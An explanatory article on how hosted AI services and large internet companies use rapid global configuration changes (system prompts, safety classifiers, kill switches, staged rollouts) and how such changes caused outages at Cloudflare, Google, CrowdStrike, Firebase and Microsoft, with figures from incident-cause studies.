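# Rapid global configuration changes as a safety control and an outage risk for deployed AI

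## What is a global configuration change, and why does deployed AI depend on it?

A configuration change alters the settings or data that running software reads, without releasing new software. For example, when a bank lowers the daily withdrawal limit on its cash machines, the machines keep running the same program but look up a different number. Large internet companies often make such changes through a global configuration system, which sends a setting to all their servers at nearly the same time.

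Companies that offer AI models over the internet run them on their own servers, so they can rewrite a model's instructions, tighten a safety filter, replace one version with another or cut off access for every user within seconds to days, without anyone having to install anything. That makes central change one of the main safety controls over AI in use. It is also a hazard, because a faulty change can spread everywhere just as quickly. The result is a correlated failure, in which many components or services fail together because they share a cause.

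### Code, configuration and weights

A program's code is the set of instructions it follows. To change the code, an operator builds a new version and replaces the old one on each server. Configuration is the set of values the program looks up as it runs. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) explains that programs commonly read these values from files when they start, or later during execution if their designers allowed for it. A program that rereads the values while running can behave differently a second later, without a restart.

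An AI model also depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that it acquires in training and that determines how it turns a text into an answer. A program reads weights as data, much as it reads a setting. But engineers cannot usually correct a model's behaviour by editing one number, so changing that behaviour through the weights requires more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests models for ChatGPT. It trains a base model on examples of good responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Before release, staff run automated evaluations, try the model by hand, check its safety and give it to a small number of users.

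What an operator changes is separate from how the change is delivered. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three changes (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). It had lowered a default setting for how much the model reasons before answering, shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line of instructions telling the model to write less. The API, through which other companies' programs reach the models, was unaffected. Although the added line was only text, Anthropic removed it in a numbered software release, so the removal could reach users only as fast as the release did. An operator with a global configuration system could send the same line to every server at once.

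Rollback, the return to an earlier version of a setting, program or model, may also be harder for code than for settings. Rolling back a setting can mean writing back the old value. An engineering guide from Google Cloud gives the example of a code release that changes the structure of a database, so that the old program would have to read data it was not built to handle.

### One request through a hosted AI service

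Suppose a user asks a hosted model to look for a bug in some software. The request typically passes through six points where the operator can intervene.

The servers first check that the account is valid and may use the chosen model. At this step the operator can block one account, a country or an entire model, and the block takes effect as soon as the servers read the new rule. The operator can block a specific group of users only if it can identify them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

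Routing then sends the request to a particular version of the model on a particular group of servers. The operator can move traffic between versions to carry out a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of servers or users first and widening the release only if checks pass. A routing change affects whichever users the operator moves. It can be quick if enough servers already have the other version loaded, but slow if they have to load it first.

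The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Changing the prompt affects every new request in the product that uses it and requires no training. This can be much faster than changing the model. OpenAI reduced the effects of a faulty GPT-4o update with a new system prompt late one Sunday night, while the rollback of the model itself began the next day and took around 24 hours.

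Next, an input classifier checks the request. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as harmful. The operator can make it more or less cautious, replace it, or turn off one of its rules with a kill switch, a control prepared in advance to quickly turn off a feature, rule or model. (Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* calls this a "Big Red Button".) Turning off a rule can take seconds, but building a better classifier takes longer. Anthropic trained one for Fable 5 between the order of June 12 and the announcement of the model's return on June 30. Requests it blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would produce more false positives (harmless requests treated as harmful) in coding and debugging work, so the user looking for a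 bug might well be rerouted.

The model then produces an answer. Its weights affect everyone whose requests reach that version, and they are the slowest part to change because new weights must be trained and tested before any rollout. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. These refusals are a type of guardrail, which is any measure around or inside a model that limits what it will do, including instructions and filters.

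Finally, an output classifier checks what the model has written. The operator can change it in the same ways as the input classifier and about as quickly, and the change applies to every user whose answers pass through it. One filter may serve many models. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to a safety filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for business customers for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). The errors affected every Gemini model offered through that service.

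An operator has to decide in advance whether a check of this kind, if it breaks, should fail open and let traffic through unchecked or fail closed and block it. In the Gemini incident, customers received overload errors, so for them the system in effect failed closed. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, now tries a third option first. Where possible, its servers fall back on the "last known good", a saved copy of the most recent configuration that worked. If no such copy is available, the choice depends on the product. For a filter that sorts human visitors from bots, Cloudflare would rather let everyone in than take a website offline. Failing open is harder to defend for a filter meant to keep the public from using a model to write attack software.

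### Quicksilver and the case for speed

Cloudflare's configuration system, Quicksilver, shows why operators build for speed and what they give up to get it. Every visit to a website on the network depends on settings, such as where to send the visitor and which pages to keep in temporary storage. Plouviez explains in *Introducing Quicksilver* that the company would not fetch these from a central database on each visit because it wanted every data centre to keep answering visitors even when cut off from central control. Engineers call this separating the data plane, which answers users' requests, from the control plane, which manages the servers. Each server therefore holds its own copy of the data.

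An older system, Kyoto Tycoon, had done this job until Cloudflare outgrew it. Reading a setting could stall while the system was writing another. In one test, the slowest 0.1% of reads took at least 15 milliseconds when nothing was being written, and over 1.2 seconds when two programs were writing at once. Servers could also miss an update without detecting the loss. In 2015 the company decided to write a replacement, Quicksilver, from scratch. Quicksilver collects changes in one place, numbers them consecutively, and passes them down through layers of intermediate servers. A server that receives number 24 after number 22 can tell that it has missed one. Further checks catch entries that arrive damaged or out of order. These checks ensure that changes are copied accurately, but they don't catch a value that was wrong before it was copied.

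A new security rule now reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare's timeline of an outage on December 5, 2025 shows that a setting sent out at 08:47 had reached the whole network by 08:48 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Speed matters mainly because attackers move quickly, though customers also like to see their changes take effect at once. Cloudflare constantly updates its bot detection because bot operators keep trying to evade it, and when researchers publish a flaw in widely used software, the company tries to block attacks before they spread. AI companies face the same pressure from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works for one user may work for anyone who copies it. Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreaks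 as soon as it confirms their severity.

At Cloudflare, a new version of a program first handled traffic from the company's own employees, then from a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team had to define success and failure in advance, and a failed step triggered an automatic rollback. New settings had none of these safeguards. In November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network failed after the company sent an oversized data file to machines across it (Cloudflare, 2025).

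Afterwards the company concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary, and by spring 2026 it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to staged rollouts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, already held code and configuration changes to a common standard. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every such change there has to pass health checks, which can compare servers that have received the change with servers that have not. Deploying settings faster than code is therefore a choice, and other arrangements work at comparable scale. They are slower, however, and KL and colleagues note that some faults appear only after hours of traffic, while other changes wait in the queue.

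Ordinary security rules can delay repairs during an outage. The login system engineers need may itself be down, or they may lack permission to make the repair. Companies therefore prepare break-glass access, which lets engineers bypass normal permissions in an emergency.

### Why many data centres do not help

Operators spread their servers over many buildings so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The protection depends on the buildings failing independently. Let *p* be the chance that any one data centre fails by itself on a given day, and *q* the chance that a shared fault takes down all of them. With *n* data centres, the chance that all fail on the same day is

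*q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*.

Suppose there are three data centres, and each has a 1% chance (*p*) of failing independently on a given day. All three would fail independently on one day in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance (*q*) each day of a shared failure that takes out all of them, all three would be down about one day in a thousand. Building a hundred more data centres would make *pⁿ* negligible but would not reduce *q*.

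A bad setting can make many servers fail at once, because servers that run the same program and read the same data will generally respond to it in the same way. This happened at Google on June 12, 2025, according to the official account quoted in Willison (2025). Google had released new code region by region, as good practice recommends, but the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy data appeared. None appeared during the rollout, so that part was never tested. When the data did arrive, with some fields blank by mistake, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds and the program crashed in every region.

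Servers can fail together even when nobody sends a change to all of them. Servers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, installed operating-system updates automatically between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC every day. On March 8, 2023, one update contained a harmful patch, and more than 90% of the servers ran the affected version of the operating system. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) shows that the servers that escaped either ran another version or had checked for updates before the patch became available to them. Differences between systems also helped at Cloudflare, where the setting that caused the December 2025 outage did not trigger the error in the company's newer traffic-handling program, which engineers had written in another programming language.

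The same applies to backup equipment. Google Cloud (2026) reports that when a London data centre lost its mains supply in October 2026, its main and standby controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors. The sensors showed voltage on a disconnected line, so neither controller started the generators. The standby controller could take over if the main one broke down, but it offered no protection against an error they shared.

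Servers running the same version of a hosted AI model hold the same weights, and within one product they usually use the same system prompt. A line in that prompt that degrades answers is therefore likely to degrade them for all of that product's users.

### Open weights and the cost of waiting

All of these controls depend on the operator keeping the model on its own servers. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies or force their owners to update, and those owners can remove any filter that came with the model. This rules out an emergency fix for everyone, but it also prevents a bad update from the developer from breaking every copy at once.

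Rushing or delaying a fix to a hosted model carries risks. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, November 2026) reported that technical teams were scrambling to repair security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the repairs were themselves causing system failures. To decide whether to wait, an operator with an urgent fix has to compare the harm that continues during each hour of testing with the chance that the fix is faulty, the chance that more testing would reveal the fault, and the damage a faulty fix would do if it reached everyone.

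## How does one bad configuration bring down a whole network?

Whether more testing would catch a faulty change depends on where the fault lies. In major outages at Cloudflare, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, new data exposed a fault in a program that had run normally until then. All three companies published detailed accounts of their outages. Researchers have also counted the causes of many smaller incidents at cloud and AI services, which gives some idea of how common such failures are.

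### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare gives requests that cross its network a bot score, which customers can use to keep automated visitors off their websites. A machine-learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

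At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers changed the permissions on that database. They wanted finer control over access so that one user's bad query would not affect others, according to Cloudflare's report on the outage. The system stores its data across many machines in an underlying database called "r0", and a second database called "default" gives users a combined view. Before the change, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those in "default", but afterwards the list also included those in "r0".

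The query that built the feature file looked up the columns of a particular table without specifying a database. This worked while only one database was visible. Once more than one was visible, the query returned duplicate columns, which went into the file as extra features.

The program that handled traffic saved time by reserving memory for the features in advance. It had room for 200, and about 60 were in use. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size and contained more than 200 features, but twice 60 is only 120. Either the query returned more than two copies of each feature or the file already had more than 60 rows, and Cloudflare does not explain which. When the program found that the file was over the limit, it had no way to handle the error and crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

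Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, updating one part of the database cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file otherwise. Each file went to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The staged rollout gave little protection because it limited how many database machines had the new permissions, but not how far their files spread. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, since internal errors rarely clear up by themselves and then return.

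Engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. There had recently been a series of large ones. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. It ran entirely on outside infrastructure, so its failure made an attack seem more likely. Eventually the whole cluster had the new permissions, so every new file was bad and the network stopped recovering between failures.

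An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They first saw a high error rate in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. They spent about an hour and a half on it, trying measures such as limiting accounts. At 13:05 they added a bypass that reduced the damage to Workers KV and to a login service. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and tested an old one, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network.

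Most services then began to work again, but from 14:40 to 15:30 a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard customers use to manage their settings. Cloudflare finished restarting the remaining services at 17:06.

Cloudflare's two posts give different durations for the outage. The original report puts the start at 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline, so the main fix took about three hours and full recovery took more than five and a half. A month later, in *Code Orange*, Cloudflare gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the shorter figure. It also concluded there that customers would probably have noticed nothing if the program had used validated default values when it received the bad file.

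### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's outage five months earlier began in Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google Cloud's APIs. It verifies that each request is authorised and that the customer has not exceeded a quota, which is a limit on use. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. (Ventrata is a Google customer whose checkout and payment systems had trouble that day.)

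Google added a new quota check to Service Control on May 29, but the code went untested during the region-by-region rollout. At about 10:45 Pacific time (17:45 UTC) on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database and, because quotas apply worldwide, reached every region within seconds. The policy triggered the new code, which tried to use a missing value and could not handle the error, so the program crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

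Google concluded that a feature flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers. A feature flag is a setting that keeps new code switched off until engineers enable it. Here, they would have enabled the new check for one region and project at a time, starting with Google's own projects. The blank policy would presumably have done no harm while the flag was off. The crash would have come when engineers enabled the check for an internal project, where it would have affected few people.

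The new code had a "red button", a kill switch that made Service Control skip this part of its policy checks. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the incident began, and the rollout was complete within 40. Even with a control prepared in advance and a quick diagnosis, turning off the faulty code worldwide took far longer than the few seconds the bad policy took to spread.

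Small regions recovered first. In some larger ones, notably Google's us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database by all trying to read the same table, which engineers call a herd effect.

The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and the range of possible waits grows after each failure. If 10,000 programs fail together and all retry exactly one second later, the database receives 10,000 requests at once and may well fail again. If each program instead retries at a random moment within the next second, and that window doubles after each failure, the fourth attempt is spread over eight seconds and the load falls to about 1,250 requests per second. Service Control had no such backoff, so engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery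 in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google didn't post its first incident report until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such reports. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Outside measurements broadly agree with Google's timeline. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, reported in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that the outage began around 18:00 UTC and mostly ended at 20:40. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to its software-development services. Converlens (2025), another customer, gave a much longer period, from 10:51 to 18:18 Pacific time, or nearly seven and a half hours. That period probably includes products that were still working through backlogs after Service Control had recovered.

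ThousandEyes also found that the failure looked different from place to place. Some requests to Fitbit timed out while identical requests from other regions succeeded. Requests to Spotify consistently came back as unauthorised, although users did not have to log in again. ThousandEyes compared this to lights dimming rather than all being switched off. A shared fault can therefore look like several unrelated local ones, which may make the common cause harder to recognise from outside.

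### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

An earlier failure at CrowdStrike unfolded in a similar way, but on its customers' computers. It crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals, according to KL and colleagues. The customers had installed CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can block malicious programs, but an error can crash the whole machine.

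CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program, called the sensor, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company separately sent files describing suspicious behaviour, which the sensor compared with activity on the computer. These files contained configuration data, not code, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages. It sent them 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, an account of the company's testimony to the US Congress.

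CrowdStrike introduced the fault on February 28, 2024, in a new sensor version that could detect attacks misusing the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definitions file that listed 21 fields for describing such an attack, while the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Testing did not reveal the mismatch because the test descriptions had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

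The company ran a stress test on March 5 and released the first description of this type the same day. It released three more in April. All four had the wildcard and worked as expected.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked them on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor supplied only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list into memory it could not use, and Windows crashed.

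CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair the rest, which already had it on disk. Falcon starts early when Windows boots, so an affected computer could crash again before anyone could fix it remotely. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike then added checks at several points where it could have caught the error. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplies, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Automated tests now try a specific value in every field. The company also tests every new description before release, whereas before it had relied largely on testing the first one of each type.

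CrowdStrike also now releases each of these files to a small group of computers first and then to successively larger groups, which it calls rings, pausing after each step to look for problems. Adam Meyers, a vice president of the company, described the new procedure to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, SecurityWeek reported. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the files. By July 2025 the company had added a feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the computer into safe mode, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

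### The shared pattern

The table compares the three failures, measuring times from the start of each one.

| | Cloudflare | Google Cloud | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the faulty code had been in use | not stated | 14 days | 142 days |
| Time for the bad data to spread | seconds | seconds | up to 78 minutes |
| Time to find the cause | just over 2 hours | 10 minutes | not stated |
| Time to replace, bypass or withdraw the bad data | about 3 hours | 40 minutes | 78 minutes |
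| Time to recover | over 5½ hours | up to 2 hours 40 minutes for Service Control | about 10 days for 99% of sensors |

In each case the program contained a bug that did nothing until particular data arrived. A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if something triggers it during the rollout. Google could have extended its rollout by another month and still found nothing, as long as no policy made the new code run. CrowdStrike listed its earlier successful releases among its reasons for trusting the July update, but all four had the wildcard, so they repeated the same test.

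Dormant faults also appear to be common in less prominent incidents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) summarises an analysis by He and colleagues of 256 incidents in four large software systems. About 38% of the faulty changes had left the system less able to withstand a later fault. Ordinary monitoring after a change misses this damage because the later fault may not come for a long time. He and colleagues therefore deliberately cause faults in a test environment to see whether a change has weakened the system before the change reaches users.

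All three companies also trusted data from their own systems too much. Cloudflare has since promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users. Google's code did not handle a blank policy. CrowdStrike did check its data, but its validator relied on the same mistaken count of 21 fields as the people who wrote the descriptions. Because it checked descriptions only against the definition, it could not detect a mismatch between the definition and the program.

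The data then went out far more widely, and with fewer checks, than a new version of the program would have. All three companies released their software in stages, and at Cloudflare even the database change that started the trouble was gradual, but none of them released the data that the programs read in stages.

Engineers at both Cloudflare and Google were investigating within minutes, so detection was not the main delay. Google's engineers found the cause much sooner than Cloudflare's and had a switch for the failing part of the program. At Cloudflare, diagnosis took more than two of the three hours before the main fix.

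Removing the bad data did not end any of the outages. At Google, programs that restarted together overloaded a database, and at Cloudflare, returning customers overloaded the login system. Capacity that is ample on a normal day may be too small when all programs or users return at once. In the CrowdStrike outage, many affected computers could not restart properly.

The part that failed at Cloudflare is much like the safety classifiers that AI companies use. Both use machine learning to check requests and need frequent, fast updates, so an AI company could break its service in the same way.

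### Counting the causes

Three major outages are too few to show how often configuration is to blame. KL and colleagues cite industry reports in which configuration and deployment changes are the largest category of triggers for cloud outages. Studies of individual incidents have more mixed results, partly because they define configuration differently.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) manually classifies the causes stated in failure reports that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020. Its seven classes include configuration, code, overload and network faults. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall and led by a wide margin among outages that affected several regions. Overload and failing machines were also leading causes of outages confined to one region. This fits the mechanism in the three cases above, since a bad setting, unlike a broken machine, can affect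 more than one location.

The same researchers found that web and cloud services now fail more often on weekdays than at weekends, whereas failures in older systems were spread evenly over the week. They suspect that new releases are responsible, because hardware failures do not depend on the working week. This evidence does not rely on what companies choose to say about causes, but it is indirect, since many business services also have more users on weekdays.

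Two studies from Microsoft focus on AI services, using internal records that outsiders cannot see. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. To analyze causes, they selected severe incidents with a detailed explanation and classified them by hand. They publish only percentages, not the number of incidents.

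Infrastructure caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration 24.5% and bugs in code 21.5%. The rest came from mistakes by customers (14.1%) and operators (12.7%). More than half of the configuration problems were plain mistakes, such as setting up far too few copies of a model. Others arose when an update to one component's settings made it incompatible with another, or when a setting was missing or too restrictive for a sudden rise in traffic. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the incidents by rolling back, somewhat more often to earlier software than to earlier settings.

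*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for running AI models. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four categories, using the cause that appeared first in its written summary if there were several.

Failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers, were the largest category, with 94 incidents (60%). The most common problems were requests that took too long and hardware that ran out of capacity. Model configuration accounted for 25 incidents (16%), mostly because of missing or incorrect headers, the labels that accompany a request. But the study counted faulty deployment templates, which are also a form of configuration, under infrastructure, where they caused about 8 of the 31 incidents. Including them raises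 configuration's share to about 21%.

That is not far from the 24.5% that Chen and colleagues found, though the similarity may be accidental because the two studies differ in period, services and categories. Ranganathan and colleagues also found that only 6 of the 156 incidents affected more than one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model, so most of the configuration faults on this platform must have stayed local. Together, the studies suggest that configuration causes perhaps a fifth to a quarter of serious incidents in AI services and may matter more in the rare outages that spread widely.

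### What published reports leave out

Many public reports give no cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* left 122 events, or 45.69%, out of its analysis of causes because their reports gave none. It excluded Amazon Web Services entirely because the company gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but attempted to extract causes only from Microsoft's because the other two companies did not publish enough detail.

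Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when building the public collection of incident reports in *CloudIR-Bench*. They considered nine providers and rejected three because most of their reports lacked detail about causes and repairs. They also left out Amazon Web Services because it had only 17 reports, though these were thorough. Even among the five providers they kept, many reports said little more than that the problem was over. If companies explain some kinds of failure more readily than others, the published causes will not be representative.

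The number of incidents depends on how researchers count them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, gathered 5,291 status reports from 17 developers of AI models, covering January 2025 to October 2026. Merging reports of the same event left 3,085 incidents, of which 709 were disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between one and 24 hours. Users may also notice different failures from the ones a company reports. The *Cloud Uptime Archive* found that four of five major failures reported by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, coincided with user complaints, but that minor ones showed little overlap.

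A more basic limitation is that incident reports leave out the changes that went well. The studies estimate what share of incidents came from configuration, but an operator deciding how to release a change needs to know what share of configuration changes cause an incident. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents in a year and configuration caused 25 of them. The incident reports would look the same whether it made 10,000 configuration changes that year, of which one in 400 led to a serious incident, or a million, of which one in 40,000 did.

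CrowdStrike's testimony provides a rare basis for estimating how many updates a company releases. At 10 to 12 a day, CrowdStrike would have released roughly 1,400 to 1,600 between March 5, when it first used the new type of description, and July 19. Nearly all of them evidently caused no comparable failure, but one disaster is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

Faults that a company catches in time are also missing from the public record. KL and colleagues report that Meta's health checks prevent a "significant number" of incidents each year from changes that had passed every earlier test, but do not give the number. The benefits of speed are equally hard to count, because when a new security rule reaches servers in time to stop an attack, there is no outage to report.

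## How can the emergency control itself fail?

Engineers usually respond to a bad change with a kill switch or a rollback. Google's red button worked in June 2025, although it was slow to take effect. Other controls have caused damage themselves, as at Cloudflare on December 5, 2025, or have been inaccessible when engineers needed them, as at OpenAI on December 11, 2024.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

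A serious flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, had become public that week. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests for signs of an attack, could protect customers who used these components. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Cloudflare decided to raise this to 1 megabyte, the default limit in a common framework built on React, to protect as many of these customers as possible.

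It released the larger limit in stages. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. They did not need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with the firewall's kill switch, which is controlled through the global configuration system. This minor change reached every server within about a minute, while the urgent security fix was still going out gradually.

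Each firewall rule has a filter that selects requests and an action to take on them. Most actions are simple, such as blocking or logging a request. The "execute" action makes the program run a second set of rules. Cloudflare used it to test new rules before offering them to customers.

The program normally handles an "execute" rule in two steps. It first runs the second set of rules and adds an entry to the original rule's result, noting where to find what they produced. Later, when it puts together the results of all the rules, it reaches a few lines that work roughly like this:

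```
if this rule's action is "execute":
    open the rule's "execute" entry
    fetch the results it points to
```

The kill switch correctly made the program skip the first step, so the test rules did not run and the program never created the entry. But the rule still had the label "execute", so the program ran these lines and tried to open the missing entry. That is an error in Lua, the language the program is written in. The program stopped processing the request and returned an error code, and visitors saw a blank page.

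Checking that the entry existed before opening it would have prevented the outage. The code had lacked this check for many years. Cloudflare says languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error because they make programmers specify what happens when a value is missing. Its newer traffic-handling program, written in the language Rust, was unaffected for that reason. But in November the newer program was the one that crashed, because its programmers had let it stop on an error, so a stricter language helps only if programmers also handle errors sensibly.

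The outage affected customers who were still on the older program and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed.

The failures began at 08:47 UTC. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back by 09:12. Of the outage's 25 minutes, 21 passed between declaring the incident and reversing the change. Yet Cloudflare says it identified the problem soon after it began, and the reversal took only about a minute to spread. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare says that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December outages. It does not say how much of the 21 minutes this accounts for, but the December outage seems to have involved both a switch that did damage and a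 delay in reaching the tools to undo it.

### Untested cases

Cloudflare's engineers had followed a written procedure. They had used the kill switch in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule.

Emergencies are rare, so a record of successful use can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose engineers have used a switch 30 times and it has worked every time. If its true failure rate were one in ten, the chance of 30 straight successes would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty successes are therefore only fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, and even this assumes that the next use will resemble the earlier ones. Cloudflare had no record of success for one type of rule, because nobody had ever switched off a rule of that type.

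Each new on/off switch also doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have just over a million. Most will be harmless, but engineers cannot test them all.

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to enable "more global kill switches for features". The December outage does not show that this was a mistake, because the switch that failed belonged to an older system, and a switch for bot detection might have shortened the November outage once engineers knew which feature was responsible. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), from Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, defends kill switches, arguing that engineers cannot foresee every problem and so benefit from more ways to change a running system. It adds that every feature meant to improve reliability also makes the system more complex, which can cause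 unforeseen failures.

Cloudflare believed that staged rollouts for settings would have helped in December, but it had not finished building them. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, thought that introducing them for all of Cloudflare's global configuration files could take months, and the two outages were only 17 days apart. In the meantime, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network.

### Removing an old switch

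A kill switch can cause trouble even when nobody is using it. Google Analytics for Firebase, a component that developers build into their apps to measure how people use them, downloads flags from Google. Some of these flags are kill switches, which let Google switch off a buggy new feature without waiting for developers to update their apps.

On September 28, 2026, Google removed a flag it no longer needed but left behind a reference to it. Mourits and Kahn (2026) explain in *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026* that the change was two lines long and passed the existing tests. When apps on iPhones and other Apple devices downloaded the new settings, the SDK tried to read the missing flag and crashed the app. The outage affected thousands of apps, some of which recorded over 5,000 times their normal number of crashes, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Thousands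 of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)*.

The faulty settings began to spread at 17:41 Pacific time. Engineers received alerts at 17:59, traced the problem to the deleted flag at 19:16 and completed a worldwide rollback at 19:52, 2 hours and 11 minutes after the crashes began. Google's public status pages showed no problem during this time. They relied mainly on measurements from Google's servers, which ran normally while apps crashed on people's phones.

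Mourits and Kahn say the bad settings reached so many apps because Google releases its kill switches globally. Global release makes sense for stopping a faulty feature, but this change was to tidy up an old flag, which was not urgent. Cloudflare also used an emergency channel for a change that could have waited. Restricting such a channel to emergencies would give it fewer chances to fail, though engineers would have less practice with it.

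The apps recovered by themselves, each crashing once and then going back to its previous settings. Developers kept receiving crash reports for hours after the rollback, partly because a phone stores its report and sends it only when the user next manages to open the app.

### Automatic safeguards that spread a failure

Some emergency controls act automatically. On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes in an outage that lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a bug in a network gateway, the group of servers through which users reach many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft had introduced the bug in July, in an update rolled out over several weeks, and it caused no problems for more than three months.

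The bug could make a server stop responding under certain kinds of heavy load. It was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker machines. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic safeguard moved Microsoft Teams traffic from a separate gateway onto this one. Nearly 14% of this gateway's servers happened to be out of service. Load then rose towards the daily peak in the United States, and servers began to fail.

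Microsoft's traffic management system responded by sending users to servers that were still working. This is normally the right thing to do, since it lets a service survive the loss of a few machines. Here it put more load on the remaining servers, which all had the same bug. If total traffic stays constant and a fraction *f* of the servers stops working, each of the others has to carry

1 / (1 − *f*)

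times its original load. With 14% of servers gone, that is about 16% more than usual. With 80% gone, it is five times as much. Within two hours the failure had spread through the whole gateway, and at the worst point more than 80% of its servers were unresponsive. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but a separate problem had stopped them from working.

Microsoft says that rollback and feature flags, the usual ways to undo a change, could not quickly reverse an update from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, then take servers out of service in large groups to install it. When servers came back without going through this process, waiting users overwhelmed them again.

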